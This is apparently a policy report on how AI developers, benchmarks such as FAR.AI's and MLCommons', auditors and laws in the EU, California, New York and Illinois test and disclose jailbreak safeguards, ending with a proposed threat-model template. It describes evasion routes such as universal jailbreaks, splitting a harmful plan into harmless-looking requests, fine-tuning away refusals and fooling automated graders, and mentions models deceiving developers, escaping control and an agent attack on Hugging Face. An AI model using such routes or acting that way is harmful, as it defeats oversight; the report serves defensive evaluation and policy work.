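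FAR.AI allows for this in its *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*, which it published with the results. The standard requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that known or easily discovered jailbreaks of the tested kinds cannot reliably produce usable help in the five domains. A developer that fails has not matched defences already in use elsewhere, but passing does not show that a model is secure.

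Two companies' models resisted every input that FAR.AI tried, which is a strong argument for holding companies to this standard. A company with a poor score could reply that stricter safeguards would block too many harmless requests. The leaderboard can't show whether that is true, because its main tests contain only harmful requests and so don't measure how often safeguards block harmless ones.

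### MLCommons: the same requests with and without an attack

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, measures how much a model's behaviour worsens under attack. For the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026, researchers sent eight open-weight models 264 requests in 11 categories, including violent crime, weapons, privacy and defamation. They then rewrote the requests using known jailbreak methods and sent them again.

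The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The researchers call the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe replies before the attack − share of safe replies under attack

Testing the same requests with and without jailbreaks helps separate the effect of the jailbreaks from the model's ordinary behaviour. But the difference between the two scores can mislead if it is reported alone. If jailbreaks raise one model's rate of unsafe replies from 2% to 20% and another's from 40% to 45%, the second model has the smaller increase (5 points against 18) but gives unsafe replies to jailbreaks more than twice as often.

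The gap also differed greatly between models. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller ones. If the overall average counts all eight models equally, the gap for the five larger ones averaged about zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than before.

Those three may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the rewritten requests. They may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. Grading errors could contribute too, because the AI graders tended to mark safe replies as unsafe. The researchers treat the finding about size as tentative because it rests on only eight models.

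Like FAR.AI, MLCommons used only known methods that don't adapt to the target. But MLCommons averages its results across methods, which makes them harder to relate to a real attacker, who can choose the best method. If one of 11 methods always worked and the other ten never did, the average attack success rate would be 9%. FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks would include the method that worked.

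The assumed access also doesn't fit the models well, because people who download the weights can do more than send messages. The scores are therefore most relevant to people who use a copy hosted by someone else or who lack the skill to modify their own.

MLCommons discloses the number of requests, the access route and the categories, but keeps the attack prompts, templates, code and detailed settings private. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can review the evidence under controlled conditions. FAR.AI also redacts operational details, and offers the full report on request to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers.

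Both organisations published how many inputs they tried and by which route. The Frontier Model Forum gives developers no clear guidance on these details. FAR.AI also published its threshold for success and its estimated costs. These disclosures weaken the argument that developers must keep the same details of their own tests secret.

MLCommons decided what to publish after consulting industry partners and others, and its paper has co-authors from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia. The benchmark is therefore not fully independent of the industry, although no single developer controls the results.

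### Bans, monitoring and vetted accounts

A tester with an ordinary API account can see whether the model gives a harmful answer, but not what the company does afterwards. If a reviewer noticed the conversation the next morning, closed the account and repaired the filter, FAR.AI would still count the attack as a success. Its results for Grok 4.5 could therefore overstate the danger if SpaceXAI monitors accounts well, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

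Independent testers could test a developer's bans by behaving like attackers, waiting to be banned and then returning under another name. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. It also notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that many rigorous audits require more than sending inputs and reading replies.

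Vetted accounts are even harder to test from outside. FAR.AI's result of zero for GPT-5.6 Sol applies to a standard API account, not to GPT-5.6-Cyber, the more permissive model for approved security professionals. Testers outside the vetting programme cannot measure what someone could do with a stolen vetted account.

Ordinary testers often can't tell which safeguard stopped them. A refusal may come from the model's training or from a filter around it, and the difference matters to a customer who reaches the model through a platform with different filters. OpenAI solved this problem for four outside organisations by giving them a special testing API. Testers need the developer's cooperation to get this information, and they then need some protection from the developer's influence.

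### AEF-1 and SecureBio's practice

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, wrote AEF-1, a standard titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the forum's founding members include METR, RAND, Transluce and SecureBio, and that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

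SecureBio, which helped write the standard, explains how it applies AEF-1 to its own biosecurity tests:

- **Access.** SecureBio asks for a version close to the one the public will use and another without filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it had for each test and states publicly if its access was inadequate.
- **Independence.** It sometimes accepts money from companies to cover costs, but never on condition of a particular result. It discloses this funding and other potential conflicts of interest, and lets no developer control its work.
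- **Analysis.** SecureBio chooses its methods and writes its own public reports. Developers see a report in advance and can identify confidential business information for removal.
- **Disclosure.** It publishes the results, settings and dates of access unless they are too sensitive. Developers can't remove a result because it makes them look bad, and SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

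The rule on access would require SecureBio's own report on GPT-6 Astra to state which configuration its refusal figures apply to. OpenAI's card does not include this detail.

SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 by keeping some test tasks entirely private and checking whether models do worse on them than on the tasks it shares. It also forbids companies to train on any part of its tests. Where publication is appropriate, it releases its own report or statement alongside the company's, so readers don't have to rely on the company's summary.

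Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the Forum's members have close ties to the AI industry through donors and staff who move between organisations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he lists gaps in AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest. He writes that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that the standard does not expressly bar a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator, and that the evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

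Several of these gaps look easy to close. The standard could require evaluators to disclose any job or paid consulting for an AI company within a set period, such as the past three years, and any offer under discussion. SecureBio already discloses potential conflicts other than funding, but readers need all evaluators to answer the same questions in order to compare them.

Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer. An evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to avoid offending the company, even without threats or payment tied to the result. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. FAR.AI's leaderboard avoids much of this pressure because its tests need only API access, but that access reveals little about monitoring or vetted accounts.

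In September, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to let these evaluators examine both models and safeguard practices, which could include how a company handles bans. Evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, and should be open about their access and the terms of their work.

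The letter also calls for several evaluation organisations at each company and encourages them to share where their conclusions differ. That makes it harder for a company to rely on one friendly evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators to reduce the risk that they grow too close to the company. But if the company chooses the replacements, it could drop a harsh evaluator, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from normal rotation. A published rotation schedule, agreed before the first test, would make an early removal visible.

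## Laws and official guidance: what must be told, and to whom

The AI safety reporting laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois don't require developers to publish who they expect to attack their models, what access those attackers would have, or how many attempts their testers made. EU regulators can obtain much of this information privately. From 2028, Illinois will require an outside auditor to visit each large developer every year, though the auditor's job is to check whether the developer followed the law and its own policy.

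The EU rules are in the AI Act and in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. California's main law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, in the version set out in Senate bill *S. 8828*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In September, California added SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern AI auditors. The table also includes AI 800-1, draft guidance on misuse from the US standards agency NIST.

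| | Must the developer state a threat model? | Must it report how well safeguards work? | Who receives the report | What it may redact | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code and AI Act | Risk scenarios, in "appropriate" detail | Yes, as part of a Model Report | AI Office; in some cases the public gets a summary | Sensitive details, in the public summary | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
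| California SB 53 | No | Only as far as its own framework provides | The public | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details, with reasons | No routine check | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | No | No | The state, which learns the evaluators' methods | Similar details, in the evaluators' reports | State-designated evaluators, if a company hires one | None for developers |
| California AB 1405 | No | No, but auditors must report their results | The audited company | Trade secrets, in the auditor's published procedures | Registered auditors, from 2029 | Auditor's removal from the registry |
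| New York RAISE Act | No, but its framework must be "in detail" | As in SB 53 | The public | As in SB 53 | No routine audit; a state office oversees the law | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | As in SB 53 | The public; an auditor sees unredacted versions | As in SB 53 | Independent auditor, every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | Recommends threat profiles | Recommends openness about misuse risk | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Nobody | None |

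The three state laws impose their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

### What the EU's AI Office can see

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attack and document the tests. Companies can meet this and related duties by following the Code or in another way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

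A company that signs the Code writes a Framework that sets out levels of risk, which risks the company considers acceptable, and the protections needed at each level. It must give the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose AI, unredacted access to the Framework within five business days of confirming it. The company must confirm the Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, so the Office should have about a week to read it before launch.

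The Code's closest equivalent to a threat model is a risk scenario. Signatories must develop scenarios for each serious risk they identify, but the Code requires only that the number and level of detail be "appropriate". One company might describe a biology graduate who spends two months questioning a chat product through several accounts, while another might write that "a malicious actor obtains help with a pathogen". The AI Office could object that the second scenario is too thin, but the Code doesn't list what a scenario must include.

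Each model also needs a Model Report, which covers the risks the company found, the tests it ran and the protections it added. Under the Code, companies should not only test the model but also consider the software around it and the computing power available to users, because both can change how well the safeguards work. METR's template for companies writing a Framework (METR, 2025) includes a section on the effectiveness of mitigations.

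The European Commission's Code also requires a company to reassess its Framework, without waiting for the annual review, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its safeguards have become much less effective after launch. A universal jailbreak that spread online would probably qualify.

Most of this stays between the company and the AI Office, which must respect the AI Act's confidentiality rules. Signatories publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they can leave out anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

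Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls. It could ask a company which account type a reported percentage came from, or how many banned users returned under another name. An outside tester like FAR.AI can't learn either of these through an API.

### California: the company's own policy decides what it must report

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a policy for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including applying mitigations, reviewing whether they are adequate and using third parties to assess how well they work. With each new model, the company must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under the framework.

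Whether a company has to report a safeguard test therefore depends largely on what it promised. If a company's framework commits it to 500 hours of expert red-teaming before every launch, it must do that work and include it in its summary. A company that promises only to "apply appropriate safeguards" has much less to summarise.

The penalties add to the incentive to promise little. A large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, so a cautious lawyer would advise against promising 500 hours of testing. The main pressure against weak frameworks is public criticism, since the law sets no minimum for the tests. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as "very light-touch", with transparency as the means of holding developers accountable.

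The law also requires companies to list a model's intended uses, the general restrictions on its use and the kinds of output it supports, such as text or images. These items resemble parts of a threat model, but a company doesn't have to connect them to its tests. It could list images as an output but test only written answers.

#### Which attacks count as catastrophic

The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

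- the model gives "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes with "no meaningful human oversight"
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

This definition specifies part of the threat model: the harm and, for weapons, the level of help. It omits the attacker's skill, budget and access route. A company could comply with the law by considering only novices or only well-funded groups, as long as its framework allows this.

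The clause on cyberattacks is narrow. Suppose a skilled criminal directs a model step by step as it writes an exploit, checks each result and then shuts down a port, causing $2 billion in damage. On a plain reading, the attack falls outside the definition because the criminal oversaw the model throughout. It would probably fall inside if the criminal gave one instruction and left the rest to the model. The cyber safeguard tests that Anthropic reports for Fable 5 and OpenAI reports for Astra cover help to human attackers, a danger that California's definition appears to leave out.

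The law also excludes information that people could find elsewhere in a "substantially similar form". This exclusion is sensible for a fact from a textbook, but it is harder to apply when a model gathers 40 scattered public facts, corrects the mistakes and puts them in order, because the finished plan wasn't public.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, so these gaps exist in all three states.

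#### Redactions and summaries

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

This is a good rule. A reader who sees "we removed two biological scenarios because they describe steps towards a weapon" knows that the scenarios exist and can ask who has reviewed them. A company would also need a reason for redacting the number of hours its testers spent, and public safety would be a weak reason.

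However, a company can often avoid the duty to explain redactions by writing a summary. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments from large developers, and the duty to explain applies to redactions. A two-page summary of a 200-page safeguards report leaves out most of the report without redacting anything. For example, OpenAI's full Safeguards Report for Astra is private, and the system card summarises it. On a plain reading of the law, OpenAI doesn't have to list everything the summary omits.

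The state doesn't automatically receive the full version either. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their *internal* use of models, and those summaries are exempt from public records requests. The law sets up no similar confidential reporting for models that the public can use, so officials generally start with the same summary as everyone else.

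#### False or misleading claims

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

This clause could become the most useful one for judging safeguard claims. Suppose a company advertises that it "blocks 99% of attempts to get help with biological weapons". It tested only single messages in its chat app, but it also sells the model through an API without the same filters. The Attorney General could argue that the claim misled API customers. There would be little basis for that argument if the company had added "in our chat app, for single messages".

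A vague claim is harder to test and to challenge in court because it doesn't specify what it covers. The company can argue that "attempts" never meant persistent attackers, and the Attorney General then has to show what a reasonable reader would have understood. A precise threat model makes it easier for both the company and the state to show whether the company tested what it described.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The ban on misleading statements about risk applies to smaller frontier developers too, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

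### When a jailbreak becomes a reportable incident

Finding a universal jailbreak doesn't by itself trigger an incident report in any of the three states. The laws define a critical safety incident as one of four events:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- theft of, or tampering with, model weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
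- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

If a stranger emailed a company a method for getting its model to help with nerve agents, the company could fix the filter without telling any state official. If someone then used that method to cause a catastrophe, the company would have to report it to California within 15 days, and to New York and Illinois within 72 hours. All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

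This high threshold spares agencies thousands of reports about minor jailbreaks, which people find all the time and which might cause an agency to miss the serious ones. Lawmakers could instead require early reports only for universal jailbreaks that produce detailed help with weapons on a public service. The EU approach is closer to this, since a serious weakening of the safeguards is grounds for reassessment even if nobody has been hurt.

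The laws also treat changes to safeguards differently from changes to models. A California developer must publish a new transparency report for a new model or a "substantially modified" one, and its own framework explains how it decides which changes count as substantial. Google, for example, apparently added filters around Gemini 3.1 Pro between May and July without changing the model's name. A company that removed such filters without retraining the model could argue that the model was unchanged and needed no new report.

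### New York dropped its audit but can add new rules

The first version of New York's law, which the governor signed on December 19, 2025, was stricter. It required large developers to give state officials access to unredacted safety protocols and to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). They also had to publish the audit report with appropriate redactions.

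After negotiating changes with lawmakers, the governor signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with one modelled on California's, removing both the audit and the officials' right to unredacted protocols. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises companies to check, among other things, whether they can reuse their existing safety policies to comply.

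New York's wording could still help readers more than California's. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while a California framework describes how it "approaches" them. A sentence such as "we apply appropriate safeguards" might pass in California but seems too vague for New York. How much detail is enough will remain uncertain until the state issues guidance or a court decides.

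The rulemaking clause may be more important. The New York State Senate's text creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as sending frameworks to the office, if they would help safety and transparency. Under that wording, the office could plausibly require companies to state the assumed attacker, access route and number of attempts for every published safeguard result, without a new law. Companies could challenge such a rule, but it would fit the law's stated purpose.

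### What an Illinois auditor will check

Illinois copied most of California's framework and transparency rules and added an audit requirement that New York had dropped. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit the law's most significant departure from California's and New York's. Large developers must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later.

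The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect secrets, the company can require the auditor to read them on company premises and can limit note-taking and copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must assess the company's internal controls and describe the audit's methods, the kind of information the auditor reviewed, any conflicts of interest and any material departures from the law. A reader could therefore learn that an auditor had reviewed the full safeguards report, even if the company kept that report private.

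The Illinois General Assembly requires an audit of whether a company complies with its own framework. If a company promises in its framework to test safeguards against novices, the auditor checks whether it did so. The auditor doesn't have to consider whether well-funded groups are the greater danger, or attack the filters to see whether they hold. A company with a weak threat model could therefore pass the audit by following it.

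The company sends state officials the redacted report and may still make the permitted redactions if they request access. Elsewhere, the law exempts any unredacted audit report in officials' possession from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain one in some cases, but the audit section doesn't entitle them to it. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider with a clear right to see everything.

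That makes the choice of auditor important. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois has required an audit by a profession that doesn't exist yet. Accounting firms know how to run an audit, while organisations such as METR and SecureBio know how to test models. The law requires experience with people who understand frontier model safety, so the two groups may have to work together. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the law.

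### California's two laws on auditors

SB 813 and AB 1405 begin to build that profession, but neither obliges an AI developer to undergo an audit.

SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show expertise in assessing AI risks and explain the metrics and methods they would use. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a designated organisation must report each year to the agency and the Legislature on its standards, methods and funding. It doesn't have to report the results for any particular model. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework".

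Another clause might give companies a reason to volunteer. If someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, a court can treat an audit done to one of the law's standards as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. A developer that had paid for a serious test of its safeguards could use it to show that it had taken care. But the clause may also tempt companies to choose a lenient evaluator.

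From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with California law to register with the state. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars individual auditors from seeking a job with a company while they are auditing it. It also bars an audit firm from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a major role at the company in the work under audit. These rules close two of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1.

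The audit report must also describe its limits, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access. A line such as "we could not test account bans" would be useful to a customer. But the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

Neither law fully solves the problem of dependence. When METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model METR used came from the same family as the one involved in the attack. Few nonprofits could pay that bill themselves, and free credits don't prove bias, but relying on them every year would add to the pressure not to offend OpenAI.

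Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California's laws are a first step towards audit requirements. If she is right, lawmakers will have to decide whether auditors should check a company's paperwork or try to break its safeguards.

### NIST's draft and the clause that could give it force

NIST deals with threat models more directly than the state laws do. Its draft AI 800-1 advises developers to write threat profiles, which describe who might misuse a model and what they would try to do with it. It also advises developers to be open about how they manage the risk of misuse. The Frontier Model Forum criticised this guidance in 2024, and NIST issued a second draft in January 2025.

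A developer can ignore this guidance without paying a fine. But all three state laws require large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry consensus" best practices (New York's wording) into their frameworks. If NIST adopted threat profiles in a final document, a company would find it hard to leave them out of that description. It could argue that voluntary guidance isn't a standard, or explain that it had chosen another method, but the public would learn something from either answer.

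The same clause could help STREAM or GovAI's proposal if enough companies adopted either one. Today, a company can reasonably say that the industry has not agreed on how to report safeguard tests.

### What the first duties have produced

Most of these duties have not started. New York's begin in 2027, Illinois' audits in 2028 and California's auditor registry in 2029. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so the state has the longest record in the United States.

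SB 53 lets a developer publish a system card instead of a separate transparency report, as long as the card contains the required information. The cards for Fable 5 and Astra both summarise risk assessments, give results and describe outside testing, so they cover the law's main headings. But they also have the gaps described earlier, including Anthropic's undefined "bad actors" and OpenAI's unnamed testers.

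California's law requires a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". "Extent" more naturally suggests how much they did, such as the number of hours they spent or which configurations they tested, though a developer could read it as requiring only a sentence that outsiders took part. California could make these reports more useful by explaining the word, without changing the law.

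California's emergency office must publish anonymised information about critical safety incidents every year from 2027, and New York and Illinois will follow in 2028 and 2029. None of these reports has to include a jailbreak that hasn't led to a critical incident.

In 2026, the US government used export controls to suspend Fable 5, its strongest known action that year over a model's safeguards. Officials did not have to publish their evidence or show that Anthropic had published a false statement or broken its framework.

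A $1 million state penalty is at most 0.2% of revenue for any company that counts as large, and far less for the biggest developers. The EU could fine a company with €20 billion in turnover up to €600 million. State fines can add up, because each violation counts separately, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity. Even so, a large company might decide that a $1 million fine costs less than delaying a launch.

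### Can the public trust a confidential report?

Reporting privately to a regulator has advantages. A company can disclose the biological scenarios and unfixed weaknesses that would be dangerous to publish, which is also the purpose of the Frontier Model Forum's restricted tiers. It can admit a bad result without helping a rival. A regulator that receives reports from several companies can also notice that one tested only novices while the others tested funded teams.

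The objection to reporting only to a regulator is that the public can't tell whether anyone checked the report. The regulator may have nobody available who understands a 200-page report, or it may read the report and object, and the company may launch anyway. From outside, both cases look the same as a careful review that found no problems. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, so a company's signature doesn't replace a review.

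Fable 5's return shows the difficulty, since the public learned of the government researchers' favourable verdict only from Anthropic.

A regulator could answer much of this objection with a short public notice such as: "We received the unredacted report on March 3. Two specialists reviewed the biology safeguards for the chat product and the API. We did not review the vetted-user programme. We have one unresolved objection." Nothing in that notice would help someone build a weapon. Illinois will similarly require auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed.

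Companies might quote such notices as government approval, a risk that California's lawmakers anticipated in SB 813 by requiring the agency to state that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. Publishing an unresolved objection might also encourage attackers to look for the weakness, so a regulator might withhold the objection until the company had fixed the problem. But the regulator could still publish the date and scope of its review, so a customer using the vetted programme would know that nobody in government had looked at that programme.

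## What a published threat model should specify

No report, standard or law covered so far includes everything a reader needs to interpret a safeguard result. Only three of the thirteen companies in the 2025 transparency index published any evaluation of their mitigations, and the US state laws don't require a threat model. But each source covers some part well, and combining them gives ten fields that a published threat model should specify.

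| Field | What to state | Clearest example | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat actor | Skill, money, time and expected number | The worked safety case by Clymer and colleagues | The public |
| Access route | Product, platform and type of account | OpenAI's results for ordinary and Daybreak accounts | The public, except for weak routes the company hasn't fixed |
| Output type and grading | Kinds of output tested, and the rule for a harmful answer | FAR.AI's leaderboard | The public gets the rule; a regulator gets the answer keys |
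| Harm pathway | The kind of harm, and where the model might help | STREAM's sample answer | The public gets an outline; a regulator gets the steps |
| Attempts and adaptation | Number of attempts, hours, and whether attackers could adapt | FAR.AI's leaderboard | The public |
| Active safeguards | What was on and off during the test | OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra | The public; a regulator gets the settings |
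| Success criterion | The overall result that would count as failure | FAR.AI's 75% threshold | The public |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless requests blocked, and what they were | BioTIER | The public |
| Exclusions | Attackers, routes and outputs left out | MLCommons' benchmark | The public, after the company fixes known weaknesses |
| Trigger for a new test | Events that make the result out of date | The AI Security Institute's advice on retesting | The public |

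Most of this information would not help an attacker. Epoch AI likewise doubts that information hazards fully explain why AI companies publish so little about their biological tests.

### Threat actor

A developer should state the attackers' skill, money and time, and their likely number, because a word like "novice" can describe different people. The novice in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues works alone with less than $30,000, while the sample answer in STREAM, the checklist by McCaslin and colleagues, describes a small group with about $15,000. A safeguard that stops the lone novice might not stop the group, whose members could divide the work and open several accounts.

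Attackers can also use money in place of skill. Someone with $30,000 and no technical ability could buy a jailbreak that took an expert weeks to find. To prevent this, the developer in the safety case buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice might pay. A company that states only the attacker's skill therefore leaves out one of the easiest ways to get past its safeguards.

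If a published threat model doesn't specify the attacker's level of expertise, readers may assume that a result covers everyone. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* warns about both people with minimal expertise and highly skilled actors. A single percentage can't describe how well a safeguard works against both groups.

The developer should also describe its testers, who rarely match the attacker exactly. NIST's draft guidance *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) notes that a company may be unable to simulate a malicious person's resources, time or niche expertise, and that doing so realistically could be dangerous or unethical. On the sixth question in Anthropic's public red-team exercise, participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from a grader that a real attacker wouldn't have.

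Clymer and colleagues give the clearest description of attackers because it covers their skill, money, time and expected number of attempts. A company can publish all of this, because attackers already know their own budgets. If the estimate of how many attackers there are relies on police or intelligence information, the company should give that evidence to the regulator instead of publishing it.

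### Access route

Attackers can choose the weakest route they can reach, so a developer should name the product it tested, the type of account and the routes it didn't test. OpenAI does this best. It reports separate results for exploit requests from ordinary accounts (2.4% completed) and from Daybreak Blue accounts (92%).

A threat model should cover fine-tuning separately because a customer who trains a model on new examples can weaken its refusals. The developer should state whether its filters still screen the customised model's replies and whether anyone tested such a model.

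Account bans are harder to enforce when people use a model through a cloud platform or another company's app. Suppose a tutoring company rents a model through a cloud platform and builds an app for a million pupils. The refusal training comes with the model, but the developer may see only one customer, the tutoring company, and can't ban a single pupil without that company's help. NIST's draft gives platforms and app makers a role in managing misuse and notes that their design decisions can change the risk. A developer should therefore list which safeguards apply on each platform and who operates them. Anthropic kept its documentation on partner platforms internal in 2025.

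The developer should state roughly how many customers it has exempted from safeguards, a figure Anthropic left out in 2025, and which safeguards it has lifted for them. It should give the customers' names to a regulator rather than publish them, because a public list would show thieves whom to target.

Most safeguard results stop applying once people can download a model's weights. Protections built into the weights, such as weight locking, may survive a download. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers safeguards for biological AI models, treats weight locking as a supplement because informed attackers recovered some of the model's capabilities. A developer that releases weights should report what people can get from the model after removing its safeguards. If it also runs the model as a service, it should report the service's block rate separately.

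A company can publish its list of routes unless it knows that its safeguards against one of them are weak. In that case, it should tell the regulator and publish the full list after fixing the weakness.

### Output type and grading

Testers can't score "harmful content" until they decide what it includes. In a hypothetical test, red-teamers make 100 attempts to get a model to help them break into a company's payroll system. One attempt produces a complete written plan. Five produce a useful part of a plan, and four produce code that works after a small correction. In three attempts, the model uses its tools to carry out a step of the break-in. Another seven produce answers that look harmless separately, but one tester combines them into a complete plan.

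| What counts as harmful | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Complete written plans only | 99% |
| Partial plans too | 94% |
| Code that needs a small correction too | 90% |
| Actions taken with tools too | 87% |
| Harmless-looking answers that add up to a plan too | 80% |

The company could publish any of these figures for the same model and the same 100 attempts.

#### Partial answers

Testers need to decide how complete an answer must be to pass, and a reasonable threshold can vary by question. In Anthropic's exercise, each of the eight questions had its own passing score. A participant could pass the sixth question with 42% of the unprotected model's average score, but needed 91% to pass the second. Anthropic had reasons to treat the questions individually, but a reader who sees only "four people answered all eight" won't know how complete the answers were.

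A threshold also needs a baseline. Anthropic defines harm as the increase over what attackers could do with only the kinds of tools available in 2023. Under that definition, an answer that repeats an old textbook adds little or nothing. A company that counts every correct statement about a dangerous subject will report more failures for the same model.

#### Code and tool actions

The developer should state whether code has to run, whether the tester could correct it, and what it has to achieve. These requirements depend on the threat actor, since a program that crashes because of a missing comma may be useless to a novice but nearly finished to a programmer.

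A model that uses tools can do harm without writing any harmful text. It might copy a password file and then write "task complete", and a tester who reads only the reply would miss the harm. The developer should record what the model did and state whether unfinished actions count. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends testing the model together with its tools, including whether it splits tasks in unsafe ways and whether people can interrupt it.

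#### A series of harmless answers

NIST's draft notes that serious harm often requires a chain of tasks, only some of which a model makes easier. An attacker could ask about each task separately and never send a request that looks dangerous. A test that grades one reply at a time would record no failures.

Grading a series of replies as a whole is harder than grading each one separately, because someone has to decide when a collection of ordinary facts amounts to a plan. It could also make a chemistry student's revision session look suspicious. A company that grades replies separately should say so. The Frontier Model Forum already advises companies to report whether a benchmark uses single questions or a series of them.

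#### Harmless test questions and mistaken graders

Researchers sometimes include harmless requests in tests of safeguards. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study of jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They checked ten requests about politics against OpenAI's usage policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two harmless questions. A model that answered all ten would have looked unsafe, even though only one request clearly violated the policy.

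Grading errors also change the result. If α is the true attack success rate, the average rate that a grader reports is

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here TPR is the share of successful attacks that the grader counts as successes, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems against which attacks succeed half the time. The grader judges 80% of replies from each system correctly, but the average attack success rate it reports is 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them.

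Grader error matters most when a developer claims to block nearly 100% of attacks. FAR.AI's automated graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes. At that rate, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail 2.3% of the time, so the grader alone couldn't confirm a claim that 99% of attacks were blocked. A developer can correct these false positives by having people read every reply the grader flags. It also needs to have them check a sample of the unflagged replies, because FAR.AI's graders missed 23.6% of successful attacks.

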